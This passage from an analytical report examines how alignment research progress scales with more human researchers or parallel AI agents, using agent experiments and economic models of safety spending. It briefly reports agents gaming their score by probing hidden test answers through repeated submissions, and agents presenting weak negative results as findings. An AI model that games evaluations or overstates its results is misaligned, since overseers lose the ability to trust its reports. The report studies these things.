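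Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the results so far, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It then posted the result and code to a forum and leaderboard shared by all five. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

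For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas.

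Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans handed in a proposal without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas.

The study can't be used to estimate λ because every failure got five agents, with no teams of one or ten for comparison. Chen and colleagues also ran two larger teams, of twelve agents each, for a week on bigger models. On the larger model, the best score reached 20.2 after one day and 38.7 by the third. The agents made 112 more submissions over the remaining 80 hours without improving on it. The stall is a diminishing return to time rather than to the number of agents, but twelve more agents of the same kind would probably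 have added little in those last days.

An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), gave nine agents the different problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Within five days, the agents recovered 97 percent of the improvement over the weak model that training on correct answers would have produced. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent. However, when the team tried one of the agents' better methods in Anthropic's production system, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

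Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That requires a λ close to 1 and very little serial time. Their nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, so 800 agents would need one hour if the work divided perfectly. But a single training run in their setup could take almost two hours, and the nine agents made progress by learning from earlier runs.

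### Progress by number of agents

The best published measurements of how performance changes with the number of agents come from software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked teams of 1 to 128 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. For one program, the document converter pandoc, they used up to 1,024 copies. The teams had no manager. Agents claimed pieces of the work, messaged each other about overlaps, and merged finished pieces into a shared version. Each team's score was the share of tests its program passed.

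| Task | Number of agents | Tests passed | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs | 1 to 8 | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.5 points |
| Five programs | 8 to 32 | 20.7% to 26.5% | 2.9 points |
| Five programs | 32 to 128 | 26.5% to 28.8% | 1.1 points |
| pandoc | 1 to 128 | 33.9% to 50.9% | 2.4 points |
| pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 50.9% to 55.1% | 1.4 points |

Over the seven doublings from 1 to 128 agents, the mean score on the five programs rises by 49 percent, or about 6 percent per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.08. This exponent is closer to r, the ratio λ/β, than to λ, because the score after six hours also depends on how much harder the remaining tests are than the first ones.

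The time teams took to reach a given score is a better guide to λ. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests at the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes, and 8 agents at 90 minutes. The team of 128 had sixteen times as many agents as the team of 8 and was about three times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.40. If the checkpoints were half an hour apart, the true value could be as low as 0.25 or well above 0.40. The single agent needed more than two hours, so the team of 128 was at least four times as fast, which gives an exponent of at least 0.29.

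These results cover one program and one threshold, and rebuilding a program isn't research. The agents knew what the finished product should do, and much of the work could be split into separate features for different agents to write. A research problem with longer chains of dependent steps would probably have a lower exponent.

How the teams organised themselves may explain why returns did not fall steadily. In the teams of eight, agents agreed on how their components would fit together and dropped overlapping tasks. In the team of 128 that worked on pandoc, agents chose reviewers with relevant experience and agreed on a standard procedure for merging work. The largest gain per doubling came between 8 and 32 agents, so an exponent measured only on the smallest teams would have underestimated the gain from the next increase in team size.

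Other evidence on large teams is thinner. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 compares teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and finds that scores rise with diminishing returns. The same paper describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that produced the proof, but nobody gave the problem to a single agent, so the result can't show how much the additional agents helped. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that using more agents greatly shortened the time needed to find a successful way to control a robot, but each agent had its own robot, so agents didn't have to wait for one as they might in a real laboratory.

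*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents, where N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and a, b and c are constants:

score = 100 · g / (g + 1), with g = a · log(bN + 1) · log(ct + 1)

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about the same amount to g, which is the logarithmic pattern rather than a constant λ. The formula fits closely, but its form already implied diminishing returns before it was fitted, so the close fit is weak evidence that returns diminish. The formula also requires the score to approach 100 as N grows, however short the time, which rules out Trammell's ceiling by assumption.

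### Independent attempts and communicating teams

Additional agents can make independent attempts, of which only the best counts, or join a team whose members build on each other's work. The gain from independent attempts depends on how often an exceptional result occurs, as in the best-of-n model. A team can do better by combining partial results, but its members may also follow each other in pursuing an approach that fails.

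*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On a programming-contest problem called AHC014, they raised the mean best score by 21 percent, or about 10 percent per doubling of the number of agents. They achieved no gain on a task derived from improving the training of a small language model. Agents that could communicate did 13 percent better than separate agents on one task but slightly worse on AHC014. Progress levelled off with or without communication.

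Sharing experience can even make results worse. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes agents that tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, in seven combinations of task and model. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those of independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those of agents that shared without roles. These ranges imply that in at least one combination, sharing alone led to programs at least 10 percent slower than independent work did. Agents that all read about the same early success may all try to refine it, and separate roles are one way to prevent this.

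Chen and colleagues tested the value of sharing in the sycophancy experiment by removing the forum. The share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. But the comparison used one run per condition, and repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than this drop. Removing internet access but keeping a stored literature review *raised* the result to 29.4 percent, a change about as large that is hard to explain except by chance.

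A third use of extra agents is to check the others. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), up to seven agents looked for unanswered questions in a field and kept only those that enough of them agreed on. Going from one agent to seven cut the number of questions per task from 6.2 to 3.9, while the rating of the best question stayed at about 4. The average rating was highest with three agents. The test covered only ten tasks, but adding judges would plausibly raise the average rating without improving the best question.

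### Copies with the same ideas

Copies of a model can share knowledge more easily than members of a human team, which pushes λ up, but they also tend to think more alike, which pushes it down. Trammell writes that this similarity could slow progress even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

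Even when sharing findings takes little effort, its usefulness depends on the method. Wen and colleagues let agents search a database of findings by keyword, search it with a more capable tool, or keep a full copy of all findings in their own workspace. The full copy worked best in preliminary tests, because agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

The agents often tried similar methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 percent of those for power seeking used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers who had published on each failure already favoured these approaches.

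Both groups measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is highest when agents use all families of methods equally often. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to spreading attempts evenly over 2^H families. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues distinguished eight families, so the maximum was 3 bits. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea had 1.9 bits at first, or 3.7 families. Teams that started from one shared idea had 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

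The two groups disagree about whether more variety helps. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and ended higher than nine without them, which soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training. Chen and colleagues ran each kind of team seven times and found no benefit from five different starting ideas. The teams given no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

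One possible reason for the disagreement is that Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave theirs detailed proposals, which the agents soon abandoned. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse when given specific ideas written in advance. The two teams also studied different problems. If the literature already points to the best approach for jailbreaks, agents all choosing it does little harm, but on a less familiar problem it could mean that nobody tries the approach that works.

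Chen and colleagues also tried forcing agents to be original by having an AI judge reject any proposal it classed as predictable. The winning methods were much more novel than either the usual agent methods or the human ideas. On a broader test of behaviour in conversation, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* takes another approach, in which agents periodically discard their session and start afresh. On one task, a team that did this finished 15 percent ahead of separate agents that kept their sessions.

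Developers could also mix different models or train copies to think differently. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more varied than human teams, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. If so, an exponent measured on identical copies today would be too low for later teams.

### Two tests that would measure the limit

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed period to work on a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The results would show the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the series with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change that size, which his argument about an intelligence explosion depends on.

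A complementary test would use the record of past improvements to estimate which ones people could have found at the same time. An experimenter could add each improvement to the original program by itself. If it helps, researchers didn't need to find the others first. Suppose a record contains 40 improvements and the longest chain of dependent ones has eight. If each took equally long to find, even unlimited researchers could have made the same progress at most five times as fast as by finding them one by one. The test would probably overstate how much of the work could have been done in parallel, because a change may work in the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without the discoveries that preceded it.

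Nobody seems to have published either test. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* comes closest to the first, since it compares one agent with four and one of its tasks involves training a small language model, but two team sizes aren't enough to locate a turning point. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search by Prime Intellect for faster ways to train NanoGPT. The search reportedly beat a human baseline, but that result doesn't compare different numbers of agents. The experiments on teams of programmers have the right design, with the same model and time limit at every team size, and researchers could apply it to NanoGPT with little change.

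### Research without an automatic score

All of these experiments depend on a score that a computer can calculate, and a higher score need not mean progress. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. Agents in the study by Wen and colleagues worked out some of the hidden test answers by submitting slightly different predictions and watching the score change. More agents can find more such shortcuts, so measuring λ by points gained may overstate it for the underlying problem.

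Many alignment questions have no score, such as whether a safety argument is sound or whether a concept of honesty is the right one. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on similarly open-ended questions from AI research in general. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to an AI model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

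The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious aims. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

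Both runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. More copies might not have helped either. If each copy independently had a 2 percent chance of writing a good paper, 100 copies would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. But if the copies all share the same poor judgement about what counts as evidence, the chance could stay close to 2 percent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and saw nearly all the same failures, which suggests that mixing models may not help much.

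This evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

Even if some copies wrote good papers, somebody would have to pick them out. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on the exact question, who spent days on their reviews. Reviewing a hundred papers this way would take hundreds of days of expert time, so the speed of the research could depend on how many people can judge the papers rather than on how many agents write them.

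The similarity between agents is also a problem when they judge research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. The UK AI Security Institute adds that common training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of humans. Suppose an agent reviewing a proof has a 70 percent chance of catching any given error. Ten reviewers with independent blind spots would miss almost nothing. But if every copy overlooks the same fifth of all errors, ten or even a thousand copies would still miss that fifth.

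## What the plausible values imply for alignment progress

Nobody has measured λ for alignment research, but we can work out what the usual values would imply if they applied to it. The table includes 0.2, the average in the meta-regression by Sequeira and Neves; 0.4, which is close to the estimate for Stockfish; 0.5, which is just a round number in between; 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues assumed in an appendix; and 1, at which parallel work carries no penalty.

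| λ | Twice the researchers multiply the rate of progress by | Researchers needed for twice the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 32 times as many |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 5.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 | 2 times as many |

These figures are calculated with the stock of knowledge held fixed at today's level, so they give how much faster a larger field would progress at first, not how much further it would get in a decade.

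The safety organisations on the 2025 list had about 620 technical staff. To work twice as fast, the field would need about 1,240 people at λ = 1, 1,560 at 0.75, 3,500 at 0.4 and nearly 20,000 at 0.2. If staff kept growing by 21 percent a year, it would reach these sizes after about 3.6, 4.9, 9 and 18 years. Two people who agree that hiring helps could therefore disagree by more than a decade about when the field will double its pace.

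### When ideas also get harder to find

To see how far a larger field gets, one has to solve the growth equation. Multiplying both sides of it by A^β gives

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = θ · I^λ

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. If effort I stays constant and β is above zero, A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year. Starting from a stock of knowledge A₀, after t years it reaches

A^β = A₀^β + βθ · I^λ · t

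After a long time, the starting stock hardly matters, and A is close to (βθ · I^λ · t)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives

ln A ≈ (1/β) · [ln(βθt) + λ · ln I]

Doubling I multiplies a field's knowledge by 2^(λ/β) in the long run. The larger field stays ahead by that factor, but its proportional growth rate eventually matches the smaller field's because it works on harder problems.

Suppose, for example, that λ = 0.5, β = 2, the stock starts at 1, and the present staff initially increases it by 10 percent a year. Doubling the staff raises that initial rate to 14.1 percent.

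| Years from now | Knowledge with present staff | Knowledge with twice the staff | Lead of the larger field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 13% |
| 50 | 3.32 | 3.89 | 17% |
| 100 | 4.58 | 5.41 | 18% |

The larger field's lead approaches 19 percent (a factor of 2^0.25), much less than its initial 41 percent advantage in speed. After ten years, the larger field's knowledge grows by 3.7 percent a year and the smaller field's by 3.3 percent. An observer who compared only those two growth rates would infer a λ of about 0.15, although the true value is 0.5.

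The benefit looks larger when measured in time. The bigger field reaches a stock of 1.73 after 7.1 years instead of ten, whatever the value of β. Time saved is the more relevant measure if alignment requires a particular result before a deadline. If every addition to knowledge makes AI a little safer, the 13 percent lead also matters.

The solution assumes constant staff, but alignment research has been growing. When effort changes, I^λ · t becomes the sum of I^λ over all the years so far, so we can compare a field that doubles today with one that stays on trend. The next table gives the time to reach a milestone that would otherwise be ten years away. In the last column, staff grow by 21 percent a year with or without the extra doubling.

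| λ | Years with twice the staff, no further growth | Years with twice the staff, 21 percent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

A growing field gains less from an immediate doubling because it would have reached the same size anyway in 3.6 years. The doubling therefore can't bring a milestone forward by more than 3.6 years, even at λ = 1. For a milestone ten years away, the plausible gain is 1.1 to 2.9 years, compared with 1.3 to 5 years for a field that does not grow.

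### Steady work or a late surge

Because A^β depends on the sum of I^λ over the years, a λ below 1 favours spreading the same amount of work over more time. If λ = 0.5 and 100 researchers produce 10 units of progress a year, they produce 100 units in ten years. If a funder instead waits eight years and then employs 500 researchers for two, the same 1,000 researcher-years produce about 22 units a year, or 45 in total.

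The usual case for waiting is that later work may be better informed, because researchers will have newer models to study and better tools, and will waste less effort on problems that turn out not to matter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two such reasons. Many alignment experiments need AI models, and more capable models may understand instructions better and behave more reliably. The author also expects diminishing returns as researchers solve the easy problems, and faster progress as more of them work in parallel. The author guesses that these effects combine to produce roughly linear progress, with each year of research lowering existential risk from AI by about one percentage point from a starting level of 50 percent. At that rate, removing the risk would take about 50 years. The guess implies that better models and a larger workforce together just offset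 the rising difficulty, which nobody has tested.

We can at least calculate how much better informed the late work would have to be for the surge to match the steady programme. The steady programme also benefits from better models in its last two years, so the surge has to make up for the eight years it missed.

| λ | Output of the surge, if all years are equally productive | Productivity needed in the last two years for the surge to match steady work |
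|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% of steady work | 10.5 times as high |
| 0.4 | 38% | 4.4 times |
| 0.5 | 45% | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 67% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 100% | no change |

With a high λ, modestly better tools and models are enough to justify waiting. At λ = 0.2, late researchers would have to be more than ten times as productive as early ones, which is hard to believe unless AI systems do most of the work.

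If λ is 0.5, work in the last two years is twice as productive, and a funder can pay for 1,000 person-years over ten years, then employing 100 people throughout yields 120 units of progress. Employing 500 people in only the last two years yields 89. The best plan falls between these, with about 62 people for the first eight years and 250 for the last two, and yields 126. A funder who expects later work to be better informed therefore has a reason to expand later, but only a weak reason to do little now.

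Two other assumptions in the calculation favour the surge. The first is that the funder can find 500 competent researchers at once, although new research leads take years to train. The second is that the funder knows when the last two years begin. If powerful AI arrives a year early, the surge loses half its output and the steady programme loses only a tenth.

However, earlier effort can't replace some late work, such as finding any flaws that researchers can discover only by studying the last generation of models before the deadline. The power law treats work in different years as interchangeable, so it undervalues keeping people and money in reserve for this work.

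### More researchers or faster researchers

λ applies only to the number of researchers, not to their speed. Researchers working at the same time can't use one another's unfinished results, so 50 of them are not equivalent to one researcher who works 50 times as fast and finishes each piece before starting the next. If everything in a field happened 50 times as fast, including the experiments, progress would also be 50 times as fast, whatever the value of λ.

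The value 0.4 came up in an online exchange about a hypothetical company whose AI workers are far more numerous than human researchers and 50 times faster. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers raises the rate of progress by a factor of 50^0.4, or about 4.8, which is equivalent to a roughly fivefold increase in speed. Matching a 50-fold increase in speed would take about 18,000 times as many workers.

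By the same arithmetic, making human researchers faster can speed up progress as much as hiring many more of them. At λ = 0.4, doubling the staff raises the rate of progress by 32 percent, as would tools that made every current researcher 32 percent faster. At λ = 0.2, making them 15 percent faster would match the effect of doubling the staff.

AI companies may be able to trade the number of copies for speed. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model, or 1,000 copies at ten times the speed. With λ = 0.4, the 1,000 faster copies would make about four times as much progress, because the extra speed multiplies the rate of progress by 10 and having fewer copies divides it by only about 2.5. How far a company can make this trade depends on the hardware.

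Faster workers still have to wait for experiments. If experiments take 20 percent of the time now and can't be shortened, making all other work 50 times as fast makes the whole only 4.6 times as fast, about the same gain as from 50 times as many workers at λ = 0.4. In the same exchange, a participant suggested modelling research as a tree in which some results depend on others. People who imagine a deep, narrow tree expect little from faster workers, while those who imagine a wide one, with ways around any slow step, expect research to go several times as fast. Another participant doubted that such models would add much beyond the economic literature and observations of how parallel AI research is today.

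### The race with capability research

The deadline for alignment research depends mostly on capability research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. If capability research also has diminishing returns, a low λ slows both alignment and capability research.

Suppose the number of capability researchers rises tenfold while the number of alignment researchers only doubles. At λ = 1 in both fields, capability research becomes ten times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, so alignment's pace relative to capability falls to a fifth of what it was. At λ = 0.5, the two speed up by factors of 3.2 and 1.4, and alignment's relative pace falls to 45 percent of what it was. At λ = 0.2, it falls to 72 percent. A lower λ in both fields therefore helps the slower-growing field keep pace, which would hurt alignment if it were the one growing faster.

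The long-run result is similar if each field's knowledge grows at r times the growth rate of its effort, as in Jones's account of whole economies. If effort grows by 20 percent a year in alignment and by 40 percent in capability research, and r is 1 in both, knowledge will grow at about those rates. If r is 0.5 in both, the rates fall to about 10 and 20 percent. Capability knowledge still grows twice as fast, but the ratio of capability knowledge to alignment knowledge takes about twice as long to rise by any given factor.

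Slower capability research also leaves more calendar time, which is especially valuable if much of alignment research has to happen in sequence.

Even if capability research faces the same penalty, a low λ makes it harder to speed up alignment by funding alignment alone. Suppose that alignment needs 20 years with its current staff, and capability research will create dangerous systems in ten. If capability staffing stays the same, alignment has to go twice as fast to finish in time. That takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1, but 5.7 times as many if λ = 0.4.

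The exponent may also differ between the two fields. If λ is 0.6 in capability research and 0.3 in alignment, and both fields quadruple their staff, capability research becomes 2.3 times as fast and alignment research only 1.5 times as fast. Alignment's pace relative to capability research falls by a third, even though both grew equally. Alignment would have the lower exponent if, as Soares believes, more of its work must be done in sequence. But capability research employs far more people, so it may be closer to its parallelization ceiling, and further hiring would then add less.

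When the alignment field is much smaller than the capability field, moving researchers into it speeds up alignment research far more than it slows capability research. With 10,000 capability researchers, 500 alignment researchers and λ = 0.5 in both fields, a switch of 500 people from capability to alignment speeds up alignment research by 41 percent and slows capability research by only 2.5 percent. The alignment speedup would be smaller at first if the newcomers suffered the losses that Hill and co-authors found among researchers who change subjects.

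### Gan's models of safety research

Several formal models of AI policy assume diminishing returns to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, whether a regulator can promise limits on both monthly risk and development time depends on how much protection safety research produces.

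The company initially gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety. If it changes that share to s, the speed at which it learns about safety changes by a factor of

y = 1/2 + 1/2 · (s / 5%)^(1/2)

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as learning from studying models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. Doubling safety's share of computing power raises total learning by 21 percent, and quadrupling it raises total learning by 50 percent. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, it uses 20 times as much for safety as before but learns only 2.74 times as fast.

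Over the whole twentyfold increase, this is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.34. The local exponent rises from 0.27 for the first doubling to 0.39 for the doubling from 10 to 20 times the original amount, whereas in most models of parallel research it falls. It rises here because the half that needs no computing power makes up a shrinking share of the total.

In the model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from all later AI systems. With the original 5 percent of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger, so halving the danger takes about eight months. With all computing power, halving it still takes 2.9 months, so returns to effort at a given time diminish strongly. But in the main scenario, a month of work removes the same percentage of the remaining danger no matter how much the company already knows. Safety ideas therefore do not get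 harder to find, and β is zero if knowledge is measured by the factor by which it reduces danger.

The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. By the end, without any safety knowledge, the danger would be about 57 times the limit the regulator wants to impose. To meet that limit, the company has to halve the danger 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety throughout.

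The regulator also fears that a rival will catch up if development falls more than 12 months behind, so the company has at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as in the scenario, no plan could keep both promises. This figure is a minimum because the company must also develop the AI. Gan shows that one workable plan needs safety research to be 0.69 times as productive. In this plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

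A simpler rule slows development just enough to stay within the risk limit and uses the freed computing power for safety. The limit is set so that the delay is 12 months at the scenario's productivity. The delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. For these figures, the danger is adjusted at each productivity level so that full-speed development always has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without that adjustment, weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, and the delays become 33 and 76 months. Either way, halving productivity more than doubles the delay, making it longer than the lead of a country only a year ahead of its rival.

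The minimum time also depends on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5 in the formula. With the same limit and the same productivity at the original share, an exponent of 1 would cut the minimum time from 17.2 months to 4.5, and 0.75 would cut it to 9. An exponent of 0.2 would raise it to 33 months, longer than the 30 available. These exponents give very different results for a crash programme because it multiplies effort by 20 instead of 2.

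Gan also examines whether the company should do extra safety work early or late. In each case, the company stops capability research for 12 months, moves the computing power to safety and then resumes the original schedule. Doing this at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if, in addition, half of what the company learns at the start stops being useful for the final models. In that case, the best pause starts a little after nine months and lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

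This somewhat supports doing the work early, despite the argument that later work is better informed. But the result comes from a scenario in which capability rises slowly for most of a year, so waiting a few months does little to improve safety research. It also concerns when a company should pause during 18 months of very rapid development, not when to hire people over a decade.

In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the computing power should come from customers or capability research. Capability research also has square-root returns, so halving its share slows it by 29 percent at a given moment. This delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the supply of computing power did not keep growing. Diminishing returns in capability research therefore make it harder to gain time by cutting its resources.

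Extra safety effort can still help at these values. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the period, the share of computing power used for safety could rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. That almost triples the computing power for safety but raises the speed of learning by only 36 percent. Yet the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent when the company makes more of the same total sacrifice in the early months. Gan favours early effort because what the company learns then protects it against more of the danger still to come.

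Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing for a commercial prize. If each had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, they would learn about 1.6 times as fast, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If they instead agreed on the slower pace that best served their joint interests, the period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance would be 4 percent. They learn far more from the extra time than from the extra computing power because learning in the model rises in proportion to time but much less than in proportion to effort.

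None of these results is evidence about the true exponent. The input is computing power, not headcount. Studying models that customers already use may need no extra chips, but it still needs people, so more researchers could speed up both halves of the learning. Gan chose the equal split and the square root as illustrations. The productivity of safety research is based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors limited each company's risk. To derive a productivity from these estimates, Gan assumes the second case is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. Safety research looks quite productive in the model largely because the forecasters believed a year of caution would help a great deal.

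### Jones's model of spending

An economic model of how much to spend against AI risk could contain a comparable assumption about λ. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes diminishing returns, but of another kind. If N people each spend x on reducing the risk, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Spending reduces the removable part exponentially, but the rest remains however much people spend. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent over ten years and half of it is removable. A sum equal to one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and a second such sum would eliminate half of what was left.

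At low levels of spending, the risk removed is close to proportional to the amount spent. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years removes 6.7 percent of the removable risk, and spending 2 percent removes 12.9 percent. Returns diminish strongly only at very high levels of spending. In the main case, Jones calculates that the best amount is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which removes about two-thirds of the removable risk. Doubling that amount would raise the share removed only to 89 percent.

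Only total spending matters in this formula. One percent of GDP a year for ten years has the same effect as 10 percent in a single year, so a late surge would do just as well as steady spending. This result, which Jones does not defend as a claim about research, comes from treating the whole decade as one period. The model's diminishing returns therefore resemble β more than λ.

The simulations also assume how effective spending is, with the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranging from 0 to 99 percent. In most of them, it is still worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and the average amount worth spending is above 8 percent, without counting the welfare of future generations.

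Large spending can be worthwhile even when returns are low. In a rough calculation, Jones supposes that spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its current level. With a 1 percent risk and a value of life equal to 180 years of consumption, it is still worth spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. That responsiveness of 0.01 is a twentieth of the lowest λ in the table of plausible values, though it concerns risk, while λ concerns progress. The simulations that favour spending nothing mostly combine a small risk with measures that do little to reduce it.
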